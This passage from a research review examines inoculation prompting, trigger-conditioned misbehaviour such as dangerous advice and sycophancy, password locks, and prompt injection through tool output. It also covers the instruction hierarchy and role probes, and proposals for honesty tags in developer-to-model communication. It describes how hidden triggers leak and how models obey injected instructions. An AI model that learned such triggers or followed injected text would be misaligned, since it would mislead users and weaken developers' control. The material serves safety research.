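| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | Introducing itself | Sycophancy | 50.7 | 25.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | French | Capital letters | 31.1 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Stating its confidence | Poetic style | 21.0 | 14.1 | 17.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Historical background | Dangerous sports advice | 62.5 | 31.6 | 30.1 |
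| OLMo 2 32B | Technical terms | Harmful financial advice | 79.1 | 28.6 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Advice on what to do in different cases | Dangerous medical advice | 72.9 | 29.7 | 19.7 |

Leakage fell in every setup. Some of the remaining leakage did not come from training, since the original models already scored between 5 and 28 under a standard prompt. Emergent misalignment also fell in all three harmful-advice setups, for example from 29.3% to 10.6% of answers in the medical one. The wanted trait usually became stronger. The score for French, for example, rose from 52.9 to 71.2. The exception was the financial setup, where the use of technical terms fell from 87.9 to 80.1.

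Repetition alone doesn't explain these gains. Plain inoculation improved when the same clean examples were repeated just as often, but stratified inoculation still did better on both leakage and the wanted trait. It differed from the repeated version only in the prompts on the clean examples.

A further test used each clean example only once. Leakage averaged 53 when every example had the inoculation prompt, 43 when the clean examples had "You are a helpful assistant" instead, and 35 when they had varied prompts. For poetic style, however, leakage rose from 20 to 30 with the single neutral prompt and to 24 with varied prompts.

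The clean examples also have to show the wanted trait. In the French setup, the researchers tried clean examples whose replies were neither in French nor in capitals. The resulting model scored about 2 out of 100 for French under a standard prompt, the same as before training, even though 90% of its training replies were in French. It had learned to use French only with the inoculation prompt. When the clean examples had French replies, the score was between 61 and 69.

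A simpler alternative is to discard the mixed data and train on the 250 clean examples for just as long. This leaked less than stratified inoculation but preserved slightly less of the wanted trait, scoring 91 against 97 on a scale where training on all the clean data counts as 100. It also damaged the financial model so badly that the researchers rejected 287 of its 600 replies as unusable. Discarding the mixed data may still be good enough for a simple trait.

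### Two kinds of sorting error

A developer who uses stratified inoculation has to decide which examples are clean, and will make mistakes. The researchers swapped replies to simulate both kinds of mistake: treating a clean example as unclean, and treating an unclean one as clean. Without mistakes, leakage averaged 22.4 across the six setups.

| Share of the group affected | Change in leakage when mixed examples pass as clean | Change in leakage when clean examples pass as mixed |
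|---|---|---|
| 5% | +7.3 | −0.7 |
| 25% | +21.4 | −1.5 |
| 50% | +36.5 | −2.3 |

The difference is even greater than the percentages suggest, because the group of clean examples is small. A 5% error rate in that group is about a dozen bad examples, which fill 60 of the 5,000 places after repetition. A 50% rate of good replies under the inoculation prompt affects about 1,875 places and does no harm. A bad reply under a neutral prompt directly teaches the model to misbehave by default, whereas a good reply under the inoculation prompt only makes the trigger less reliable.

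A developer should therefore count an example as clean only when confident that it is. This may leave very few clean examples, but repeating them makes up for much of the shortage. Repeating the 5% set to fill a quarter of training gave about the same leakage as using a 25% or 50% set of different clean examples once each. Even a 1% set helped considerably when repeated. But repeating the 5% set further, to fill half of training, slightly increased leakage.

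These simulated errors were random, but a real classifier would tend to miss subtle cases or whole topics. Nobody has measured how much harm those errors do.

### Diluting the trigger

Stratified models still show the unwanted trait when the prompt requests it, but in the French setup the condition was very narrow. The exact inoculation prompt produced a score of 90.6 for capital letters, while differently worded requests for capitals averaged 14.0. In the harmful-advice setups, the condition remained too broad in one respect. Prompts with the same structure as the trigger, such as "You give thorough financial advice", caused more leakage than any other kind that didn't request the trait.

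The researchers tried to weaken the trigger itself through what they call backdoor dilution. They kept the inoculation prompt on the mixed examples but replaced 5%, 25% or 50% of the replies with clean ones. Leakage under other prompts hardly changed on average, and the models kept the wanted trait. Under the inoculation prompt, the unwanted trait fell roughly in proportion to the share of replies replaced, so replacing half removed about half of the effect.

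We would expect this from the training objective, because nothing in the input predicts which kind of reply will follow. Dilution can therefore make a trigger less reliable but can't remove it. To remove it, a developer would have to replace every bad reply, and with that many clean replies they would not need inoculation.

### The password experiment

Password-locked inoculation is meant to prevent anyone without the password from activating the trigger. The researchers added a clause to the inoculation prompt saying that the prompt applied only when the word "dziew" was present. They chose this word after trial runs with several rare strings because it best separated right from wrong passwords, so another password might work less well.

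The table shows how they divided the 5,000 places in four of the six setups. The other two were almost identical.

| System prompt | Password | Reply | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompt | Right | Mixed | 3,750 |
| Inoculation prompt | Wrong | Clean | 281 |
| Inoculation prompt | None | Clean | 93 |
| Prompts that don't request the trait | Wrong | Clean | 657 |
| Prompts that don't request the trait | None | Clean | 219 |

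The wrong passwords in training came from a list of 24. For the test, the researchers used nine new wrong passwords and three altered forms of the right one (in square brackets, in capitals and in full-width characters). The next table gives the scores for the unwanted trait.

| Unwanted trait | Right password | No password | Highest of the 12 wrong or altered passwords | Right password with a neutral prompt |
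|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 75 | 23 | 40 | 46 |
| Capital letters | 87 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Poetic style | 70 | 12 | 16 | 30 |
| Harmful financial advice | 91 | 21 | 24 | 30 |
| Dangerous sports advice | 88 | 26 | 30 | 26 |
| Dangerous medical advice | 97 | 32 | 31 | 55 |

Outside the sycophancy setup, wrong and altered passwords had about as little effect as no password. In the sycophancy setup, the password in square brackets partly unlocked the behaviour, but how much varied widely between training runs. Emergent misalignment followed the same pattern, with 50–77% of answers misaligned with the inoculation prompt and the right password, compared with 2–16% with any other password or none.

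The lock was weakest in the last column, where the right password with a neutral prompt should have done nothing but clearly raised sycophancy, poetic style and dangerous medical advice. The training data can explain this, because it includes the inoculation prompt without the right password but never the right password without the inoculation prompt. As in the earlier illustration with two tokens, nothing in the data pushed the password's own influence back to zero. The researchers did not try the obvious next step of adding the missing combination with clean replies.

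One training run, on poetic style, used a reserved token from Llama's vocabulary instead of the password. The score was 74 with the token and the inoculation prompt, and 20 with the token and a neutral prompt. That 20 is lower than the 30 for the ordinary password, but one run isn't enough to show that reserved tokens are better.

Africa and Holmes repeated the password experiment on newer models and got worse results. They rated how dangerous the models' sports advice was, from 0 to 1. With the password in brackets, Gemma scored 0.55 higher than the original model, although brackets had made no difference in the earlier sports setup. OLMo scored 0.65 with the right password and 0.50 with none, so its dangerous advice barely depended on the password. Filtering out the password wouldn't solve the problem, because close misspellings also triggered dangerous advice in Qwen, and almost any variant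 did in Gemma.

The two experiments used different models, and Africa and Holmes also trained with a learning rate ten times lower. Their models may have learned too little from the examples with wrong passwords, but nobody has tested this explanation. The same training data may not produce an equally exact lock in another model.

### Removable weights instead of a prompt

The method in *Inoculation Adapters* uses no trigger in the input. The developer first trains a LoRA adapter on data that shows only the unwanted trait, which can come from an unrelated source. The developer then freezes this adapter's weights and keeps it attached while training a second adapter on the mixed data. Like an inoculation prompt, the frozen adapter leaves less of the unwanted trait for the second adapter to learn. The developer discards the first adapter before deployment.

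Unlike inoculation prompting, inoculation adapters work even when no prompt can bring out the unwanted behaviour in the original model. In one test, the training replies were in French with every letter shifted by a cipher, which the original model could not produce on request. Models trained with inoculation adapters learned to write ordinary French without reliably learning the cipher, while the model trained with inoculation prompting still learned the cipher.

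The researchers looked for unexpected triggers in three setups where inoculation prompting had created them. They used prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its sentence structure, shared its keywords or mentioned the subject of the training data. Models trained with inoculation prompting misbehaved under all four kinds of prompt. The basic adapter added no triggers in any setup.

Two variants did leave some triggers. Both add gates that learn to turn the frozen adapter down for some inputs, so that the model keeps more of the wanted trait. With gates on the frozen adapter only, weak triggers appeared in one setup. With gates on both adapters, clear triggers appeared in two setups, though they were still much weaker than those from inoculation prompting. The triggers may appear because the second adapter has to learn the unwanted trait itself wherever a gate turns the frozen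 adapter down.

An automated search also found no new triggers in the models with the basic adapter or with gates on the frozen adapter only. The search ran 20 conversations with each model and then tried the most harmful prompts on all the models. The researchers consider this only weak evidence that no triggers remain.

The basic adapter's main drawback is the loss of wanted behaviour. Across nine setups, it preserved less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting did, although the results varied widely. It did even worse in a comparison by Africa and Holmes. The models were supposed to learn to include historical background in their sports advice, but they did so in only 1–6% of answers.

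### A token with a meaning learned from documents

Another approach is to use a new token as the inoculation prompt. The token gets its meaning entirely from training, so it should have no connection to words that users type. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to teach the model this meaning during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning.

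The researchers trained a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model on 300 million tokens of synthetic documents. The documents described AI systems that misbehave in a quarantine mode, marked by the new token, and behave normally elsewhere. After ordinary chat training, they fine-tuned the model on risky advice, with a system prompt that used the token to place the model in quarantine mode. They then tested it without the token.

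The method reduced risky advice from 49% to 21% of answers and broader misalignment from 41% to 17%. Plain inoculation prompting reduced risky advice further and broader misalignment about as much. The same method failed with a 30-billion-parameter model and had mixed results with a 550-billion-parameter model. Using six times as many documents made the 120-billion-parameter model worse.

The condition was also too broad. The researchers told the model that it was an assistant in a certain "mode", using ordinary words in place of the token:

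| Word in the system prompt | Risky advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| No mode mentioned | 21% | 17% |
| Quarantine | 51% | 37% |
| Simulation | 43% | 33% |
| Sandbox | 38% | 27% |

None of these words had any effect before the fine-tuning on risky advice, so the documents alone had not made them triggers. In a separate experiment with reinforcement learning, the model often still misbehaved when the token was replaced with a synonym or the prompt containing it was negated. The strength of the effect varied greatly between training runs.

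The training data may again explain the problem. The documents described the difference between quarantine mode and normal use, but the fine-tuning data did not show it, because every example of risky advice had the quarantine prompt and there were no clean examples without it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models learn poorly from documents that limit a behaviour to certain conditions. With too many documents, the descriptions of misbehaviour may have more influence than the stated limits.

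### A token with a meaning learned from pairs

Africa and Holmes combined a new token with contrastive examples at two stages. They first taught the model what the token meant without changing any other weights. They used about 1,000 pairs of answers, where both answers in a pair responded to the same request but only one had the unwanted trait. The model had to judge, for example, whether an answer had the trait or which of two answers had more of it.

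The token then served as the whole inoculation prompt during fine-tuning. As in stratified inoculation, the data also included clean examples under varied prompts, which made up half of the training. Before deployment, the researchers removed the token from the model so that no typed text could produce it.

They compared this method, neologism inoculation, with several others on dangerous sports advice. Each cell below gives results for Qwen, Gemma and OLMo, in that order. The trigger rate is the share of misaligned answers to general questions when the system prompt requests dangerous sports advice.

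| Method | Trigger rate (%) | Danger of sports advice without a request (0–1) | Answers with historical background, the wanted trait (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 54 / 39 / 2 | 0.89 / 0.77 / 0.43 | 90 / 95 / 50 |
| Plain inoculation | 44 / 29 / 14 | 0.29 / 0.19 / 0.42 | 19 / 14 / 26 |
| Inoculation adapter | 8 / 44 / 1 | 0.32 / 0.22 / 0.32 | 3 / 6 / 1 |
| Stratified inoculation | 32 / 20 / 12 | 0.14 / 0.12 / 0.24 | 96 / 77 / 49 |
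| Stratified, with more clean examples | 28 / 15 / 7 | 0.13 / 0.11 / 0.21 | 97 / 86 / 59 |
| Password-locked inoculation | 4 / 5 / 3 | 0.13 / 0.12 / 0.24 | 97 / 66 / 44 |
| Neologism inoculation | 0.1 / 6 / 1 | 0.12 / 0.12 / 0.22 | 99 / 89 / 49 |

Neologism inoculation and the stratified version with more clean examples used the same data, but the first had a new token as its trigger and the second had an English prompt. Leakage, meaning misbehaviour when nobody requests it, was about equal, but the English prompt remained a much stronger trigger. The clean examples therefore reduce leakage, and the choice of trigger determines how easily a user can bring the misbehaviour back.

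A token that users can't type isn't enough on its own to make the condition exact. When the researchers skipped the first stage and gave the new token the same internal representation as the word "thing", typing "thing" brought the behaviour back almost as strongly as the token did on Qwen and Gemma. With a random representation, typing the letter "z" was enough on Qwen. This is consistent with measurements of the models' activations, where a random typed token reproduced 12–40% of the change made by the trained token, but about half or more of the change made by an untrained one.

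In the medical version of the task, some typed prompts still made the advice more dangerous after neologism inoculation, and OLMo included historical background in only 15% of answers, compared with 55% after stratified inoculation. Neologism inoculation also failed to contain sycophancy, because an unreachable trigger can't prevent behaviour that appears without one. Qwen agreed with wrong answers 27% of the time without being asked to, compared with 18% after stratified inoculation.

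The unwanted behaviour is also still in the weights, and restoring the token brings it back. Someone with access to the weights can search for prompts with a similar effect. One such search found prompts that led Gemma to give believable but dangerous sports advice in 71% of its answers, but the search failed with Qwen. The prompts explicitly asked for wrong or misleading advice, so they worked as requests rather than as copies of the hidden trigger.

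### Which contrasts matter

Contrastive examples make a condition more exact only for the features they vary. O'Brien and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a model both for giving risky advice and for following detailed formatting instructions. They varied the wording of the system prompt, but every training prompt included formatting instructions. After training, the model misbehaved more when a test prompt contained such instructions, even without the quarantine token. Varying the system prompt could not prevent this, because the data contained no examples in which a user asked for special formatting and got a harmless answer.

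A developer who wants an exact trigger should include training examples with each part of the trigger missing, and examples with similar inputs instead of the trigger, all followed by the correct ordinary behaviour. For role tags that should change the reply, this would mean putting the same text inside different tags.

The evidence that near-trigger examples are especially valuable is weaker than the overall results suggest. *Don't Inoculate Everything* tested each group of prompts by leaving it out and giving its share of training to the others. Leaving out the requests for the opposite behaviour raised leakage by 1.5 points out of 100, and leaving out the instruction to reject the inoculation prompt raised it by 2.0. Leaving out the neutral or irrelevant prompts had no clear effect. Both increases are small compared with the gain from including any clean examples under other prompts.

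Contrasting examples were also unusually easy to produce in these experiments. For stratified inoculation, another model wrote most of the clean replies by editing the bad ones, so the two versions differed almost only in the unwanted trait. Real datasets rarely contain such pairs, and a single reply may have several faults. In most cases, researchers also chose the test prompts by hand, so they could have missed a trigger unlike any of those prompts.

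It is also uncertain whether stratified inoculation removes the harmless-looking triggers that Dubiński and colleagues found. When the researchers repeated one of those experiments, 5 of 742 answers were misaligned after plain inoculation and 6 of 731 after the stratified version. Misbehaviour was too rare in both models for the test to show a difference.

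## Do models recognise a trusted channel by its marker?

Models recognise a trusted channel partly by its marker and partly by the text's style and position. Role tags are the most widely used intended trigger, since almost every chat model learns to give text more or less authority depending on the tags around it. The newest models follow the intended order of authority almost perfectly in some tests. But a model can pass many tests without relying much on the tags, because in ordinary training data they nearly always coincide with a certain style, subject and position.

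### The instruction hierarchy

When instructions conflict, the instruction hierarchy gives system text priority over user text, and user text priority over tool output, such as a web page the model has opened. OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) introduced this rule because models often gave a developer's system prompt the same priority as text from untrusted users and third parties. OpenAI later placed developer messages between system and user messages in the hierarchy.

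Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, an OpenAI study, define the rule as a series of steps:

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if } B_{i-1} \cap C_i \text{ is not empty} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *B*<sub>0</sub> is the set of all possible replies, and *C<sub>i</sub>* is the set of replies that satisfy the instructions of role *i*, counting down in authority from the system. Each role narrows the choice unless that would leave no reply. If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no reply satisfies both, so the user's request is ignored. If the user instead asks for an answer in French, both instructions apply.

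Read literally, the formula has some odd results. It treats each role's instructions as one set, so a user who asks for the PIN and for an answer in French gets neither. It also requires the model to follow an instruction in a web page to answer in capitals if no higher-ranked role has objected. Yet Guo and colleagues describe tool output as untrusted, and other researchers count obeying such an instruction as a failure.

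### How well models follow it

When the system message and the user gave conflicting instructions, older chat models mostly followed the user. Geng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Control Illusion*, put one instruction in the system message, such as to write at least ten sentences, and an incompatible one in the user's message, such as to write fewer than five. The six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, obeyed a single instruction 75–91% of the time. When the instructions conflicted, their average rates of following only the system's instruction ranged from 10% to 46%.

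Geng and colleagues also conclude that social cues influence models more than role tags do. To test this, they put both instructions in the user's message and attributed them to sources of different rank. The table shows how often three of the models followed the higher-ranking source's instruction, counting only replies that satisfied exactly one instruction.

| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* over a blog | Majority over minority |
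|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 14% | 54% | 57% | 66% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24% | 32% | 37% | 62% |
| GPT-4o mini | 48% | 70% | 73% | 78% |

Each instruction appeared with each social label in turn, so a model that ignored the labels would score 50%. Against that baseline, only the majority label clearly swayed all three models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet sided with the intern and the blog more than half the time. The low scores in the first column reflect a preference for the user's instruction, which may come from its role or from its place beside the task, so they don't show that the models ignored the role tags.

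Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, isolated the effect of the system message by comparing each conflict between two instructions with a version in which both were in the user's message. Moving one instruction to the system message made Gemma 4 31B follow it 45 percentage points more often and gpt-oss-20b 20 points more often. But it made two Llama models follow the instruction 26 and 29 points less often, and Qwen2.5-7B 15 points less often. Within the Gemma 4 family, the effect grew with model size, from about zero in the smallest model.

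Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message in 10% of conflicts. A linear probe on its activations, read before it began to reply, predicted which side it would follow with 97% accuracy, compared with 80% for a prediction from the type of conflict and the style of the prompts. On four types of conflict, adding a suitable vector to the activations raised obedience to the system message from 13% to 53%. For two of those types, this worked only when the system message contained one particular instruction, so the vector may have made a certain kind of output more likely rather than making the model defer to the system message.

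Newer models do much better. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), a study by the security firm HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts. The last two columns of the table divide the results for tool output by whether the model had to protect the form of its answer or private information.

| Model | System over user | User over tool | Tool output: form of the answer | Tool output: private information |
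|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT 5.4 | 98% | 97% | 88% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 96% | 93% | 87% | 100% |
| GLM 5 | 86% | 72% | 38% | 91% |
| Grok 4.20 | 93% | 61% | 53% | 47% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60% | 5% | 1% | 2% |
| Average of all 32 | 85% | 70% | 50% | 80% |

The tool tag is the same in both of the last columns, so a model that relied on it alone should do about equally well in each, but GLM 5 does not. It may have learned to recognise dangerous requests rather than tool output. Alternatively, models may accept harmless formatting requests because these don't conflict with anything the user wants, as the formula above would allow. That can't be the whole explanation, because models also resisted only 45% of the instructions to misreport what the tool had returned, which clearly conflict with the user's request.

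A warning in the system prompt can make a model much more likely to resist instructions in tool output. Grok 4.20 resisted 31% of them without a warning and 89% with a detailed one. The model could apparently identify such instructions but did not reliably ignore them without the warning.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the most recent scores, with 99.99% on the company's instruction-hierarchy tests and a rise from 96.23% to 99.79% in resistance to malicious instructions in third-party content. OpenAI used an automated attacker, GPT-Red, in developing both the training and the tests. In these tests, as in those of McCauley and colleagues, the instruction to resist is always in the lower-priority text, so a model could succeed by recognising either the tag or the kind of request.

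### A model that seemed to have learned roles

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, ran experiments to distinguish these two possibilities. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on OpenAI's 2024 work. They then gave it system prompts with restrictions and put a sentence cancelling them in either the system message, where the model should obey it, or the user's message, where it should not. The fine-tuned model refused 99.2% of the time when the sentence was in the system message and 99.8% when it was in the user's message. Before fine-tuning, the rates were 74% and 100%, so the training had made the model less sensitive to roles.

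For their main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 harmless examples. The system message set a task, and the user's message contained the text to apply it to, which could also be read as a request. One task was to say whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical. The user's text was "What if humans could live forever?", and the right reply was "Hypothetical".

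In the adversarial test prompts, users tried to extract the system prompt or get past a password check. The training data contained no such attempts, so the model could not do well by remembering them. The table shows how often it resisted.

| Test | Original model | After the first training | After training with swapped examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorTrust Hijacking | 4% | 33% | 72% |
| TensorTrust Extraction | 4% | 33% | 96% |
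| Gandalf Ignore | 0% | 86% | 94% |
| Gandalf Summarization | 10% | 90% | 94% |

The model had learned to treat certain types of task, such as checking grammar, as instructions and to follow them wherever they appeared. The scores in the middle column could suggest that it had begun to learn roles, so Wang and colleagues swapped the contents of the system and user messages in their validation examples. The model's replies stayed largely the same, whereas a model that recognised roles would have switched to carrying out the other text.

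The researchers then added swapped examples to the training data, with replies that followed whatever was now in the system message. The last column shows the resulting scores. Longer training can't explain the gain, since the settings imply that the model saw about 1,000 examples this time, compared with about 2,300 before.

The improved model still didn't rely on the tags. It treated whatever came first as the instruction. Adding general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" before the main system instruction cut the model's accuracy on one test from 100% to below 50%, while adding them after it did much less harm. The instruction also had less effect when empty filler tokens moved it away from the start, or when only the position numbers attached to the tokens changed. Swapping the contents could not correct this reliance on position, because the system message still came first in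 every example.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the role tags are too weak a signal. Models have seen few of them in pretraining but already have mechanisms that pick out the start of a text. Training the tags' representations as well changed the Llama model's scores by at most three points.

A stronger signal, a gap in the position numbers between the two roles, helped more. If the last system token had position *k*, the researchers gave the first user token position *k* + 1 + *d* instead of *k* + 1. With *k* = 8 and *d* = 512, for example, the user's text starts at 521. Even without swapped examples, this raised the TensorTrust Extraction score from 33% to 62% in Llama and from 70% to 92% in Gemma 2 9B. The gains on TensorTrust Hijacking were smaller, at 4 and 13 points, and one of Llama's other scores fell by 5 points.

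The model still has to learn what the gap means, so the gap is another intended trigger. Its advantages are that it changes the position of every user token, not only the boundary, and that users cannot imitate it through their wording.

### Role probes

In these experiments, models sometimes behave as if they had misjudged a role, but the results don't show whether the models represent the role wrongly or represent it correctly and ignore it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) investigated this with role probes, which are linear classifiers that estimate a token's role from the model's activations.

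Ye and colleagues trained probes on passages of web text that did not come from conversations, putting each passage inside five tags: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The words were identical in all five versions, so the probes could learn only what the tags changed. Training on ordinary conversations would not have separated the effect of the tags from that of writing style, because text in user tags also sounds like a user.

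The researchers then applied the probes to real conversations. In an exchange about gardening, the probes gave an average probability of 85% that gpt-oss-20b's reasoning was reasoning. Without any tags, the figure was 83%. When the researchers put the whole conversation inside user tags, it was 85%, and the probability that the reasoning was user text was only 2%.

Four models gave similar results on 200 conversations. When the researchers put text written by users inside tool tags, the probes still gave it a 76–88% probability of being user text and at most a 20% probability of being tool output. The probability that a token belonged to the system fell steadily as the text went on, with or without system tags. This fits the preference for early text that Wang and colleagues found.

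Ye and colleagues conclude that the models represent "tagged as a role" and "sounds like that role" as the same thing, but their probes may not be enough to show this. The probes were trained on neutral web text to find one direction for each role. A strong style could push activations along that direction while the model still represented the tag elsewhere. The language probes in the Gaperon study likewise failed to detect a signal that the model was using. Training new probes on user-style text in different tags would show whether the model still represents the tag when the style contradicts it.

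### The same characters as a control token and as text

A model normally receives a role tag as a single reserved token, called a control token, but the same characters can also be encoded as several ordinary tokens. Zhan, Song and colleagues (*Same Bytes, Different Authority*, 2026) used this to measure the control token's effect without changing the visible text. They placed markers next to an unauthorised instruction in tool output and counted how often the model obeyed the instruction.

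In Llama-3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B, obedience was 39–66 percentage points higher when the marker used control tokens than when it was spelled out in ordinary ones. Spelling out a marker makes the prompt longer, but adding the same number of tokens elsewhere had almost no effect, so the control token itself is a strong trigger for these models.

In Qwen3-8B, by contrast, the gap was 8 points on one kind of task and about zero on another. Suppressing Qwen3-8B's reasoning widened the first gap to 50 points, so the model seems to have used that reasoning to infer from the spelled-out marker that a new turn had begun.

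Zhan and colleagues traced the effect to the vector that represents the control token at the model's input. Replacing it with another control token's vector preserved nearly all of the effect, so the models respond to something control tokens have in common. In Llama-3.1, the vector of a similar ordinary token worked just as well, so the learned condition is too broad.

Instruction tuning strengthened the preference for control tokens in all three pairs of models that the researchers compared. During that training, control tokens appear only at real turn boundaries, so they are reliable evidence that a new turn has started.

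Developers can stop outside text from producing control tokens, but the usual setting covers only tokens that the model's configuration declares special. Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face. In 255 of them, the setting did not cover tokens that mark tool calls or tool output.

### Why models learn the marker only in part

The last two studies seem to disagree about how much markers matter, but a simple calculation shows how both results can hold. As in the earlier illustration with two tokens, a logit *z* determines a probability, here that the model treats a text as a user's instruction. The logit depends on two features, the tag *m* and the style *s*:

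$$z = w_m m + w_s s$$

The tag is +1 for user and −1 for tool. The model learned writing styles long before tags appeared in its training, so we assume it represents style three times as strongly, with +3 for text that sounds like a user and −3 for text that sounds like tool output.

In ordinary data, *m* and *s* always have the same sign. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the size of its feature, so *w<sub>s</sub>* grows three times as fast as *w<sub>m</sub>*. If training stops when *z* = 4 for user text (a probability of 98%), *w<sub>m</sub>* is 0.4 and *w<sub>s</sub>* is 1.2. The tag then contributes 0.4 to *z* and the style contributes 3.6.

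| Text | Probability inside user tags | Probability inside tool tags |
|---|---|---|
| Sounds like a user | 98% | 96% |
| Neutral | 60% | 40% |
| Sounds like tool output | 4% | 2% |

The model is right 98% of the time on ordinary data, yet it treats a user-style sentence in tool output as an instruction 96% of the time. It has learned the tag, as the middle row shows, but the tag has little effect when the style is clear. Similarly, probes can learn the effect of tags from neutral web text and still detect mainly style in a conversation. A control token can also have a large effect in a test with fixed wording, if that wording leaves the role uncertain.

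More data of the same kind would hardly help. The model already makes few errors on it, so the remaining updates are small and still strengthen style more than the tag. If the styles are swapped in half the examples, so that they have the "wrong" style for their tag, the updates to *w<sub>s</sub>* cancel out and only the tag predicts the right treatment. But as with partial triggers, the swap corrects only the features it varies.

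Guo and colleagues tried to prevent such shortcuts when they used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5-Mini on the hierarchy. One shortcut is to refuse whenever a password comes up, so they included tasks in which the system message says that the password is not confidential and a refusal counts as a failure. The model's average score on 16 tests of the hierarchy rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and unnecessary refusals disappeared on tasks like those in training. Its win rate against an older model in general chat fell slightly, from 71% to 66%.

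In this training, another model wrote the adversarial instructions, and they appeared only in lower-priority messages, so their style still predicted their role. The results by type of conflict are what we would expect if GPT-5-Mini relied partly on style. Its score rose from 84% to 95% for conflicts between system and user, and from 83% to 95% for those between developer and user. It stayed at 86% for conflicts between system and developer, whose messages are probably similar in style. That score may instead have stayed flat because the training included few such conflicts.

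A developer who wants the model to rely on the tag would also need examples where the same override appears in a system message and the model should obey it. Otherwise the model may learn to reject overrides from everyone, as the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 did when the developer's own message lifted a restriction.

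## What should a trusted channel rely on besides a learned trigger?

A trusted channel should rely on controls outside the model that limit who can produce its marker, and preferably on a signal that is not part of the text. Training alone isn't enough, because models partly judge a text's role by its style and seldom learn exactly the marker their developer intended. The model also needs some reason to think that the developer tells the truth in this channel, since even a message that comes from the developer can be a lie.

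### The honesty string

Developers often give their models false information, for example by testing them in made-up scenarios such as apparent opportunities to seize power. They also control almost everything the models read. A model that received a sincere offer, such as payment for evidence that it is misaligned, would therefore have good reason to suspect another test.

In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden suggests that a company choose an "honesty string", announce it publicly and promise never to deceive a model whose context contains it. The promise would not cover pretraining data, since people who discuss the string online may also write false things near it. The company would also promise not to deceive its models about which string is the real one. Researchers could still test models with invented scenarios, as long as they left the string out.

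Since anyone can type a public string, the proposal depends on filtering. The company would remove the string from all user input except requests it had verified as honest. Outsiders could use the string if they agreed to have their requests audited. Users could still tell the model that some other string is the real one, so the company would have to train the model to distrust such claims. Some employees might also have enough access to bypass the filter.

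A company could keep a private cryptographic key and train the model, which would know the matching public key, to trust only senders who prove they hold the private one. Finnveden knows of no such scheme that a language model could check in its own forward pass, the single run through its layers that produces the next token. The model would need an external tool for the calculation, and someone who controlled the tool could fake the result. He guesses that protecting the tool would be about as easy as filtering the trigger string, in which case the key adds little. He leaves open whether a future model could do the check unaided.

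The proposal also conflicts with some safety testing. If a model has to withstand every plausible input, testers must be free to put the string in false messages, and then the model can't rely on the string. Finnveden accepts that a company would have to choose, for each model, between testing it on every plausible input and being able to communicate with it credibly.

### Forethought's draft policy

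Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) develops the idea into rules that an AI company could adopt. It is a rough draft, published for feedback. It replaces the string with an opening and a closing tag, so the promise covers only the statement between them. The main rules are:

- Training teaches the model what the tags mean and how to distinguish them from near-copies, such as versions with different capitals or spacing. The company might give the tags their own token.
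- Only designated administrators may use the tags. The company filters them out of all other input, along with similar strings if the model can't reliably tell them apart.
- The company logs every authorised use and every unauthorised use it discovers. A compliance officer reviews the logs each quarter and publishes a report.
- False statements may appear between the tags only in pretraining data, or in tests of a model that has learned not to trust the tags.

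Training on near-copies varies only the spelling of the tags. The model would also need examples where one tag is missing, or where a message sounds like an official promise but has no tags.

Forethought leaves open whether the company should publish the tags. Publishing them would give models more evidence that the policy is real, but it would also help outsiders misuse them. The company could instead publish only a hash, a fingerprint that doesn't reveal the string behind it. But the model would again need a tool to check whether a string matches the hash, and the company could fake that tool.

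None of these rules stops the company from lying. To persuade models that it keeps its promise, the company would include evidence in their pretraining data, such as logs and internal discussions of the policy, and would not filter out examples of violations. An advanced model might then be able to tell genuine records from invented ones, or might consider such an elaborate fake unlikely. Nobody has tested this, and the company would still choose the data.

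The draft reserves the tags for cases where a model might otherwise disbelieve something important, and says their absence should normally not count as evidence of deception. This works only if the company uses the tags sparingly. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all messages to a model are honest and half are deceptive, and that the tags appear only in honest ones. If 1 honest message in 10,000 has the tags, a message without them is still almost exactly 50% likely to be honest. If 90% of honest messages have the tags, the figure falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 1), or about 9%. If a company tagged every real deployment to make the model take it seriously, the model could therefore identify tests by their missing tags.

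### The cost of a rare marker

Using a marker rarely creates another difficulty, because even a small rate of false responses can then outnumber the genuine ones. Let π be the share of messages with the real marker, *a* the activation rate on them, and *f* the share of all other messages to which the model responds as if they had the marker. The share of its responses that are to real markers is

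$$\frac{\pi a}{\pi a + (1-\pi) f}$$

In another invented example, 1 message in 10,000 carries the real marker, and the model responds to 99% of these and to 0.5% of the rest. Among a million messages, 100 carry the marker and the model responds to 99 of them. It also responds to about 5,000 of the other 999,900, so only 99 of its roughly 5,100 responses, or about 2%, are to real markers.

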